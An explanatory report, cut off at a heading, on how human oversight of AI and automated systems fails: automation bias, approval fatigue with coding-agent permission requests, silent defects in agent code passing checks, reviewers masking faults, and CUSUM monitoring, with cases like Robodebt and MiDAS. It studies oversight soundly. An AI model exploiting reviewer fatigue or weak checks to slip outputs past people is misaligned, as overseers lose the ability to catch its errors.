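The fault has doubled the number of missed bleeds, but a radiologist who assumes that every low-scoring scan is clear is still right 99.8% of the time. If a careful reading takes three minutes longer than a glance, then before the change she would have to spend 47 extra hours on low-scoring scans to find at most one more bleed. Even if she reads every scan carefully and catches both misses after the change, two misses in five weeks are weak evidence that the system has become worse, because a system that misses one bleed in ten would by chance miss two or more of ten bleeds about 26% of the time.

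Reviewers can relax even when errors are more common than this. Medical Economics (2026), a trade magazine, describes a pilot of AI note-taking in which 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors, so about one in nineteen had one. Doctors signed nearly 15% of notes without any edits. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most notes needed no serious correction and a doctor can read a note without changing it.

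Lighter checking can also be safe while a system works well. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial doesn't show what would happen if the software began to fail and readers kept checking as lightly as before.

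### A failing system that few people noticed

If reviewers missed errors only because errors are rare, they should notice once errors become common. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 participants, who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues call all the participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. Another 39.6% were residents, and the remaining 22.9% were more experienced.

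Participants learned beforehand that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then controlled its recommendations for 40 recordings, in four blocks of ten, so that it was right for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

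Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half classified the recording themselves first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second arrangement "cognitive forcing", and designers often propose it as a remedy for automation bias.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of them (12.5%) reported the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

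Human review did help. From the second block on, participants were more accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected many of its wrong recommendations, as call screeners at an American child-welfare agency did with wrong risk scores. But in the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants still agreed with the AI about 42% of the time. Their 58% accuracy was only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

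The comparison with the group that judged first is more worrying, because their first answers show how well people did unaided. Unaided accuracy held steady throughout, while accuracy with the AI fell below it from the second block on, so participants would have done better with the failing system switched off. In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time, while people working with it were right only 81% of the time.

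Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who had judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers tentatively suggest that the AI made participants doubt themselves. As the AI deteriorated, participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers were no worse than before. The advertised 96% may have contributed to this.

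Schlicker and colleagues list several limits of their study. Many participants were still in training, although experience made no difference to the results. They worked in a quiet room on one small part of a diagnosis, without a patient or any other clinical information. The system deteriorated very quickly and always in the same order, and that order may have affected the results. The last block also combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and the researchers expect fatigue and competing demands to make oversight even harder.

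### Repeated approval requests

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about the company's own coding agent, says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission requests. Most requests probably concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Fatigue may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of request differ in content, but the gap suggests that people will push back when asked about a whole plan.

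Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. None of the testers' own files were at risk in the test environment, so they may also have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the figures to support its own product, an automated check that replaces most permission requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, people would have to do several times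 better on their own projects for their approval to be a strong safeguard.

Many users have turned off some or all of the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users who skip the checks move from in the loop to on the loop, provided they still monitor the agent.

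### Checking the wrong thing

People can also check an output carefully and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Six were beginners, 23 were intermediate programmers and seven were advanced. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect, in an order that varied between participants.

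Participants could submit a program only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The checks caught visible failures, and a comment explained the problem, but they missed silent defects. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, so participants knew that passing them did not prove that a program was correct.

Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners repaired 17% and advanced programmers 57%. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

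Most of them had made some effort to check. In one task, the agent's program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose the defect, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then have been zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

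| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Received a program with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made some check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came from general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't see what it meant.

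A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because only six people contributed those 11 cases. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with repair rates from 8% to 75%, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. If the result holds up in larger studies, one correct output, rather than a long run of them, may be enough to make reviewers complacent again.

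Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Participants saw their results after the first round, and their repair rate rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants recognised more of the defects in the second round, although their confidence and the frequency of their extra checks hardly changed. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so the rates are weak evidence of how professional programmers would perform on software they know.

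### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people follow a system more by leaving them less time to check it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts assessed half the images in each session under a time limit.

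The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but the researchers found a 7% rate of automation bias. They counted a case when an expert abandoned a correct first judgment for a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate. The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

Researchers often measure this kind of influence by the "weight of advice". If I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate, the weight is (F − I)/(A − I). An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much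 as the expert's own first estimate, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

In some earlier experiments, time pressure made people rely on automation more, while in others it made them rely on it less. The difference may depend on the task. If consulting the system is an extra step, a hurried person may skip it. But if the system's answer is already on the screen, as it is in most approval steps, accepting it is the quickest thing to do.

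### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the work herself to recognise when a system has done it badly. Regular use of the system may weaken that ability. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures, compared with 22.4% of the procedures they did without it in the three months after.

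Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was partly responsible. Other explanations are possible because the researchers didn't randomly assign patients or doctors, and the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods. Three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts.

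In a randomised trial with 685 patients, colonoscopy AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients could benefit from the AI on most days but be worse off when it fails, if their doctors have come to depend on it.

### Does the design of agents make oversight worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of AI agents worsens many of these problems. Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" starts from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about its current state, so she is least prepared to take over when she is most needed.

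They argue that the user is both operator and reviewer, so every pause to check a step delays the work she wants done. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages faster than she can read them, then asks her to approve actions whose consequences depend on all of this material. As a result, she approves more actions while reading less of the material behind them. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses some of the knowledge she would need to question it.

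Mitchell and colleagues add that training may make the problem worse over time. Developers often train and evaluate models on people's responses, including whether they approve an output. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could lead models to produce more outputs like that. The next version would then be harder to review, and its users would give even less reliable feedback. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it in a deployed system.

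They consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* supports the objection more than they allow, since participants got better at finding silent defects within a single session. But those participants had seen which of their programs had failed, and a user who approves a silent defect at work may never find out.

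Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that a tired user has to read them too, and that an explanation can be wrong or make a bad answer more persuasive. They add that nobody has yet shown that well-aligned AI will need no overseers, and that the training meant to align a model may depend on the same unreliable approvals.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots or users' own accounts, so the evidence supports the individual steps of the argument better than the claim that agents make oversight steadily worse. Anthropic's figures do support the step about approval fatigue. The company and its critics also agree on part of the remedy, which is to have software check routine actions and save people's attention for decisions that need judgment.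 Mitchell and colleagues would also have reviewers regularly do the work without AI, because people who review only difficult cases still need to know what an ordinary one looks like.

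## How can reviewers who correct errors keep a fault hidden?

Reviewers who correct a system's errors protect the people those errors would have harmed, but they may also prevent complaints that could show the system needs repair. If radiologists catch every bleed that their software misses but don't report the misses, no patient is harmed and the hospital's managers have no reason to call the developer. This is masking, and it may have happened at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania.

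### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Call screeners and their supervisors decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates risk from more than 100 facts about each child and the adults involved. These facts come from 21 sources, including child-protection, jail and mental-health records, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

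For each child, the original version of the tool predicted the chance that a court would place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. It turned both predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest. A placement score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which meant the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report, but staff investigated only 61% of flagged reports. No score could open or close a case without a person's decision. The tool was still in use in 2024 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

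The fault was in the database queries that fetched the model's data. During a call, some of them returned zero instead of a count of past events or a "yes". The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none. In its 2019 account, the county says some of the code searched the tables for finished records while the data from a new call was still in temporary tables. This can produce false zeros, but the county lists it as a general lesson and doesn't tie it to the wrong scores. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others too high.

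De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the right data and compared them with what the screeners had seen and decided up to December 2017. They left out reports that the law obliges the county to investigate. If screeners had simply followed the tool, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. The actual rates were quite different:

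| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| A "mandatory" flag (all cases) | 66% |
| A "mandatory" flag that the correct score would not have triggered | 57% |

Screeners were especially good at catching reports whose scores were too low. Among reports that should have carried a flag, they chose about the same share for investigation whatever score appeared, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who then visited the families couldn't see the score, and their decisions support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers accepted more than half of the families for services when the score had been too low, compared with 15% when it had not.

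Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that screeners discounted these scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the analysis with more robust statistics in a longer study, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found a slight automation bias when screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report, though screeners still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

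### What the screeners knew

The screeners had heard the call and had experience of making these decisions without a score. They could also open the county's own records, which held the correct information. They could therefore reach the right decision without realising that a fault had made the score wrong. A screener who read about three earlier investigations and saw a score of 12 might conclude that the tool was underrating this family's risk, as any statistical tool sometimes does. The screen showed the score but none of the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have found the fault if they had seen the data, but add that a neat summary might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

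The screeners did doubt some of the scores. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports a survey of them from early 2017, about six months after the launch. Of the 18 who answered, 13 said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and two said that this happened a moderate amount of the time. They lacked confidence mainly because they believed the tool couldn't take into account a family's circumstances, such as help that was already improving matters. This was a sensible criticism of the design, and it gave them an innocent explanation for scores that the fault had corrupted.

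According to the county, screeners who saw an odd score would notify a supervisor, contact technology staff or work from the other data available. Some warnings therefore probably reached people who could have started an inquiry, but a warning that a score "seems wrong" is hard to act on when everyone expects some scores to look wrong.

The overrides were just as hard to interpret. Staff dismissed 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of the wrongly flagged ones. A manager reviewing individual dismissals could not have told a response to the fault from an ordinary difference of opinion. Even a manager who counted the dismissals would have needed the correct scores to know which reports had been wrongly flagged.

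### More than two years

According to Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), the county confirmed that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years and said it had since fixed the problem. The original version of the tool ran for about 28 months, until November 2018, so a fault confined to that version must have been present for nearly all of that time. Detecting the fault may have taken somewhat less time than the county's figure, which also includes however long the repair took.

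By the county's own account, managers reviewed monthly quality reports from the start, but the department concluded that its original checks were not good enough. It relied on analysts to spot strange incoming data manually. The design called for about 1,000 variables, many of them near-duplicates with separate code, so staff took a long time to trace a suspected miscalculation. By 2019 the county was building software to raise an alert when a variable changed, and it had given screeners a way to report surprising scores.

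A separate problem at the same hotline shows how silence among staff can delay detection. In late 2017, the hotline had too few screeners for its calls, so they began sorting reports into three piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile waited a week or two before the tool gave them a high score. The county had no monitoring that would reveal this, and frontline managers didn't report it. "We were lucky to catch the issue at all," the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote. That remark is about the piles, not the wrong scores, but the same office was running the tool at the time, and its staff coped with a serious problem without telling the people who could solve it.

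### Did the screeners mask the fault?

The screeners may have delayed the fault's discovery, but this is an inference from the facts above. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether screeners followed wrong scores. They did not study how the fault was discovered or whether it would have been discovered sooner without the screeners.

The argument that screeners masked the fault depends on which errors they corrected. A score that is far too low is the most dangerous error, because the county might dismiss a report about a child who then gets hurt, and a death would lead to an inquiry into the score. Screeners largely prevented such dismissals. They mostly let through scores that were too high, which led to needless investigations. Those would have attracted little notice, since 56% of all investigations after the tool's launch ended without the county accepting the family for services.

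Other explanations for the delay are at least as plausible. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the county's monitoring was weak. Families could not complain about a wrong score because, as the Associated Press found, the county didn't let them or their lawyers see it. If the tool had made the decisions alone, its errors would have hurt more children, but the fault might still have lasted for years, with people blaming each tragedy on bad luck or the limits of prediction.

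A wrong score can also escape notice because reviewers ignore it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, a score of 9 that should have been 12 would not have misled them, but they would not have noticed the error either.

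De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the loop can protect against a faulty algorithm, and their evidence supports this. The same corrections could have both protected children and prolonged the fault by masking it. The county told the Associated Press that its workers are "always in the loop" and ultimately responsible for deciding which families to investigate. That makes screeners answerable for decisions about families, but they could not inspect or repair the database queries.

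### Why people fix problems without reporting them

Research on hospital nurses offers more direct evidence that people who solve problems rarely report them. In *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures in how the hospitals worked. Of these, 166 were obstacles such as missing medicines, broken equipment or wrong information. In 93% of those cases, the nurse got what she needed to continue caring for her patient but told nobody who might prevent a repeat.

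For example, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean sheets, so she took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but the people responsible for supplying sheets didn't learn of the shortage, and the other unit now had fewer. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also deals with the cause. They counted a response as second-order even if it only involved mentioning the problem to a manager or the department responsible, yet only 7% of responses qualified.

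The nurses worked hard, and nine of the ten whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Hospitals prize individual vigilance, which encourages nurses to deal with problems on their own. They staff their units efficiently, which leaves nurses no time to pursue causes. They also "empower" nurses by withdrawing managers from daily work, so the manager, who is best placed to talk to another department, is seldom there. In interviews, 70% of nurses said their manager expected them to cope with disruptions by themselves.

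A quick fix removes an obstacle and with it the immediate reason to report it. Fixing the problem also feels good, as seven of nine nurses told the researchers. But the cause remains, so the obstacle returns, and the nurse spends more time on fixes and has less left for reporting. The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to these fixes. Some also stopped reporting because earlier suggestions had led to nothing.

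If reviewers behave like hospital nurses, those who are best at correcting an AI system's errors may also be best at hiding its faults. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the most experienced nurses were especially quick at getting around problems, and the hospitals had no mechanism for learning from what the nurses had fixed.

Most of the nine hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, so the sample was not representative, but there is no obvious reason to expect better reporting at ordinary hospitals. Workarounds also do a lot of good, and a nurse should not leave a bed unmade until the laundry notices a problem. *When do Workarounds Help or Hurt Patient Outcomes?*, a survey of more than 4,000 nurses in 63 American hospitals, notes that workarounds allow care to continue after a breakdown and may reflect commitment.

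Unlike these nurses, people who review an AI's output may not realize that there is a problem to report. A nurse without sheets knows that something has gone wrong, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI's score may see an ordinary difference of opinion. Her software could record the disagreement, but someone would still have to look at the record.

### A simple model of detection delay

Whether silent correction delays detection depends on how else people would have found the fault. The following illustrative model uses invented numbers to make the comparison exact.

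Suppose a system handles n cases a day and gets a share p of them wrong. Reviewers catch a share d of the errors and report a share r of those they catch. The errors they miss reach the people affected, who complain about a share c of them. Someone able to repair the fault recognises it once reports and complaints together reach a fixed number.

Without reviewers, all np errors reach people, and the organisation receives npc complaints a day. With reviewers, it receives npdr reports and np(1 − d)c complaints, for a total of np[dr + (1 − d)c] signals a day. Review speeds up detection only if dr + (1 − d)c > c, which simplifies to r > c. Reviewers must therefore be more likely to report an error they catch than the people affected would be to complain about it.

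Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of these errors, or 14 a day. The people affected complain about one error in 50, and it takes ten signals to recognize the fault.

| Arrangement | Signals a day | Days until detection | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.40 | 25 | 500 |
| Reviewers report 5% of what they catch | 0.82 | 12 | 73 |
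| Reviewers report 0.5% | 0.19 | 53 | 316 |
| Reviewers report nothing | 0.12 | 83 | 500 |

Reviewers who report one catch in 20 halve the delay, while those who report one in 200 double it. The nurses' 7% would be more than enough here, because the people affected by these errors complain even less often. A low reporting rate therefore doesn't prove masking unless the people affected would have reported errors more often. In Allegheny County, families couldn't see the scores, so c was probably close to zero and almost any reporting by screeners should have helped.

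When reviewers correct errors without reporting them, catching more errors makes the fault take longer to detect. If they caught 95% of errors instead of 70%, only one error a day would get past them, and detection would take 500 days.

Silent review leaves the number of people harmed at 500, the same as with no review, however many errors the reviewers catch. If only one person in 50 complains, it takes 500 harmed people to produce ten complaints, and silent review only spreads the harm over a longer period. In the last row of the table, reviewers make about 1,170 corrections over 83 days, and each one spares somebody. But the fault also lasts 58 days longer, and the harm in those extra days cancels out the benefit. If reviewers report any errors at all, fewer people are harmed than without review, even when detection takes longer.

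This result assumes that the first complaint still counts when the tenth arrives, which probably makes silent review look better than it is. Suppose instead that a manager counts complaints separately for each 30-day month and investigates only if a month reaches ten. Without review, she can expect 12 complaints a month, and if they arrive at random, about three months in four will reach ten. With silent review, she can expect 3.6, and only about one month in 250 will reach ten. On average, the fault would then last more than 20 years and harm about 45,000 people, compared with about 800 without review. No real system would run unchanged for that long, but the example shows how correcting errors can leave too few for anyone to look for a cause.

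The model assumes that every complaint is valid, although real offices receive mistaken ones every day and must sort them out. It gives a reviewer's report the same weight as a complaint from the public, although a reviewer such as a radiologist can often say exactly what went wrong. It treats every error as equally serious and equally easy to catch, so it can't represent a single disaster that leads to an immediate inquiry. It also keeps c the same with and without review, but people may complain less about a decision that a human has approved, which would lengthen the delay. Finally, it omits direct testing, which many organisations do without waiting for complaints.

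### Signals that go to different organisations

Even frequent signals may not expose a fault soon enough if nobody sees them all. Suppose the signals in the model are split equally among the hospital, the developer and a regulator, which don't share them, and each needs ten before it acts. On average, each then takes three times as long to collect ten. That is 75 days without review, 37 days when reviewers report 5% of their catches, and 250 days when they report nothing. With silent review, 1,500 people would have come to harm by the 250th day. One of the three would usually reach ten somewhat sooner than these averages by chance, but still much later than if they had pooled their signals.

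In practice, different kinds of evidence would probably go to different organizations. Reviewers might report to the hospital while patients complain to the regulator. If reviewers report 0.5% of their catches, the hospital would need 143 days to collect ten reports, and the regulator would need 83 days to collect ten complaints. If they pooled reports and complaints, they would have ten in 53 days. The supply chains that Cobbe and colleagues describe can therefore also leave each company with too little evidence to reveal a fault.

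### When acting on a prediction removes the evidence

Reviewers hide a fault when they reject the system's wrong outputs and correct them without reporting the errors. A fault can also stay hidden when they accept its outputs, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk can arrange a follow-up appointment after five days. If the appointment works, the patient stays at home, so a correct prediction looks wrong. Suppose a fault makes the model predict a high risk for patients who were never likely to return. They also get appointments and stay at home, and their records look the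 same as those of patients whom the appointments kept out of hospital.

If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, even thousands of records will lack enough untreated patients for comparison, as in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues.

One solution is to monitor only patients who received ordinary care, since no extra treatment has altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is valid if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare without extra treatment. The second is that doctors use information missing from the records, but the bias this creates stays the same over time. Even if one of these conditions holds, the alarm may come late, because the monitored group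 may include very few of the patients the fault affects.

### Cumulative-sum charts

The researchers use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small differences that would mean nothing individually.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of vomiting after surgery for each of 100 patients. Each patient who vomits adds 0.9 to the total, which is the outcome (1) minus the prediction (0.1). Each patient who doesn't vomit subtracts 0.1. If ten patients vomit, as predicted, the total is 10 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.1 = 0. If 20 vomit, it is 20 × 0.9 − 80 × 0.1 = 10. The total fluctuates around zero as long as the predictions are right, but climbs once they become too low.

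Nobody knows in advance when a fault will begin, so the chart considers every possible starting point and keeps the largest total:

C(t) = the maximum, over all starting patients s up to t, of (yₛ − pₛ) + … + (yₜ − pₜ)

Here y is a patient's outcome and p is the prediction. C(t) is calculated so that a long run of good or lucky results before the fault doesn't cancel out the bad results after it. The chart raises an alarm when C(t) crosses a control limit. A lower limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The version in Feng and colleagues can detect changes in either direction, and it adjusts the limit as patients arrive to keep the chance of a false alarm at a chosen level, which was 10% in most of their simulations.

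The study used simulated patients to test how doctors' trust in the predictions affects the delay in detecting a fault. With no trust, treatment did not depend on the prediction. With calibrated trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk, so a patient with a 30% predicted risk had a 30% chance of treatment. With over-trust, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below that. The monitoring chart could use only the untreated patients.

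When the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, over-trust substantially delayed detection. Doctors had treated nearly all the patients whose predictions were now wrong, so the chart contained mostly patients for whom the model still worked. But when the model went wrong for low-risk patients as well, more trust had little effect and may even have shortened the delay, because the untreated group now included many of the affected patients. Over-trust therefore hides faults concentrated among the patients for whom the system most often triggers treatment.

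Reviewers who suspect a fault can also hide it. In another simulation, doctors began to give more weight to a risk factor that was missing from the records, as they might if they sensed that the model had deteriorated. The researchers designed this change to weaken the visible signs of the fault. When it began at the same time as the fault, the chart's chance of detecting the fault fell by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model went wrong. Still, the mechanism resembles what may have happened in Allegheny County, where experienced staff compensated for a faulty score with information the tool didn't have.

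Ignoring the effects of treatment altogether is risky. In 2023 simulations by Feng and colleagues, a simple monitor that ignored them raised an alarm fastest when a fault affected all patients, but was among the slowest in some other cases. They also note that the more accurate a model is, the more likely doctors are to treat nearly everyone it considers at risk, which leaves less evidence about whether the model still works.

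Even a well-designed chart takes time to signal a problem. The 2022 study tested its method on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart began to climb in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital was treating different kinds of patients and had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. It did not cross the control limit until about six months later, even though the researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm.

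## How long did faults in government and hospital systems last, and what part did human review play?

In a simulation, researchers know the detection delay because they decide when the fault begins. For systems in real use, an inquiry, an auditor or a court usually has to work out the dates afterwards. Enough records exist to attempt this for five systems: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, a Dutch model for childcare benefits, Spain's VioGén and an American hospital tool, the Epic Sepsis Model. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, isn't AI but is a useful comparison. Robodebt wasn't technically AI either, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out, but it automated decisions that staff used to make.

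The cases fall roughly into three kinds. In some, the organisation had removed human review. In others, reviewers couldn't see what they needed to, or seldom changed anything. In the rest, people who could have stopped the fault knew about it and didn't admit it. Robodebt belongs to both the first kind and the last.

These cases overrepresent failures of review, because a fault that reviewers find within two weeks doesn't lead to a royal commission. They show a good deal about how review fails but almost nothing about how often.

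### When the organisation removed the reviewers

Australia pays welfare benefits fortnightly, and the amount a person receives depends partly on their earnings in that fortnight. Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with their income in tax records. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads income from a longer period evenly across the fortnights in that period.

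Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. She earned $26,000 over the year, or $1,000 a fortnight on average, so averaging makes it look as if she hid $13,000 while on benefits. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are unsteady.

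Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission's final report, quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the new scheme was meant to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. The Royal Commission called the removal of human intervention a key factor in what went wrong.

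A staff member reviewing the woman's file could have asked her employer when she stopped work, but Robodebt left her to disprove the debt herself. The scheme covered financial years as far back as 2010–11, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier.

Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, dates the first Robodebt pilot to early 2015 and the end of the scheme to late 2019. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the full rollout came in September 2016 and public criticism was heavy by the end of that year, but the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. SBS reports that the scheme had by then recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

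Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted by IDM, took the Royal Commission's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. That seems only half right. One of the versions that Services Australia lists was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", and because the averaging rule itself was wrong, staff told to apply it would have produced the same wrong debts.

Staff would have produced them more slowly, though. At 20,000 files a year, they would have processed about 95,000 files between early 2015 and late 2019, roughly a quarter of the number of people the scheme reached. Slow reviewers can limit the harm a fault does even if they never notice it, a purpose of human review that Crootof and colleagues call friction.

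Michigan had made a very similar mistake two years earlier, when it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Employers reported wages by the quarter. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged those wages over the quarter and treated the result as evidence that a person had worked in weeks when she claimed to be unemployed.

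According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some cases dating back to 2007. People accused of fraud faced a fine of 400% of the amount they had supposedly taken, according to a Maryland General Assembly document, and the state could also take their wages and tax refunds.

The same document describes an early warning from outside the agency, when lawyers for unemployed people noticed a huge spike in appeals. But the state's final review counted 4,955 fraud cases that went through appeals and 62,784 that didn't, so only about 7% were challenged this way. One reason was that many people didn't know in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which prevented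 timely appeals. Removing reviewers lets every error reach the public, but few people will complain if they don't know how to object or that they need to.

By August 2015, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) was describing "a mounting chorus of critics". Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that month, 22 months after they began. According to Open Minds, a review by the state auditor in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud accusation upheld.

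### What human involvement changed in Michigan

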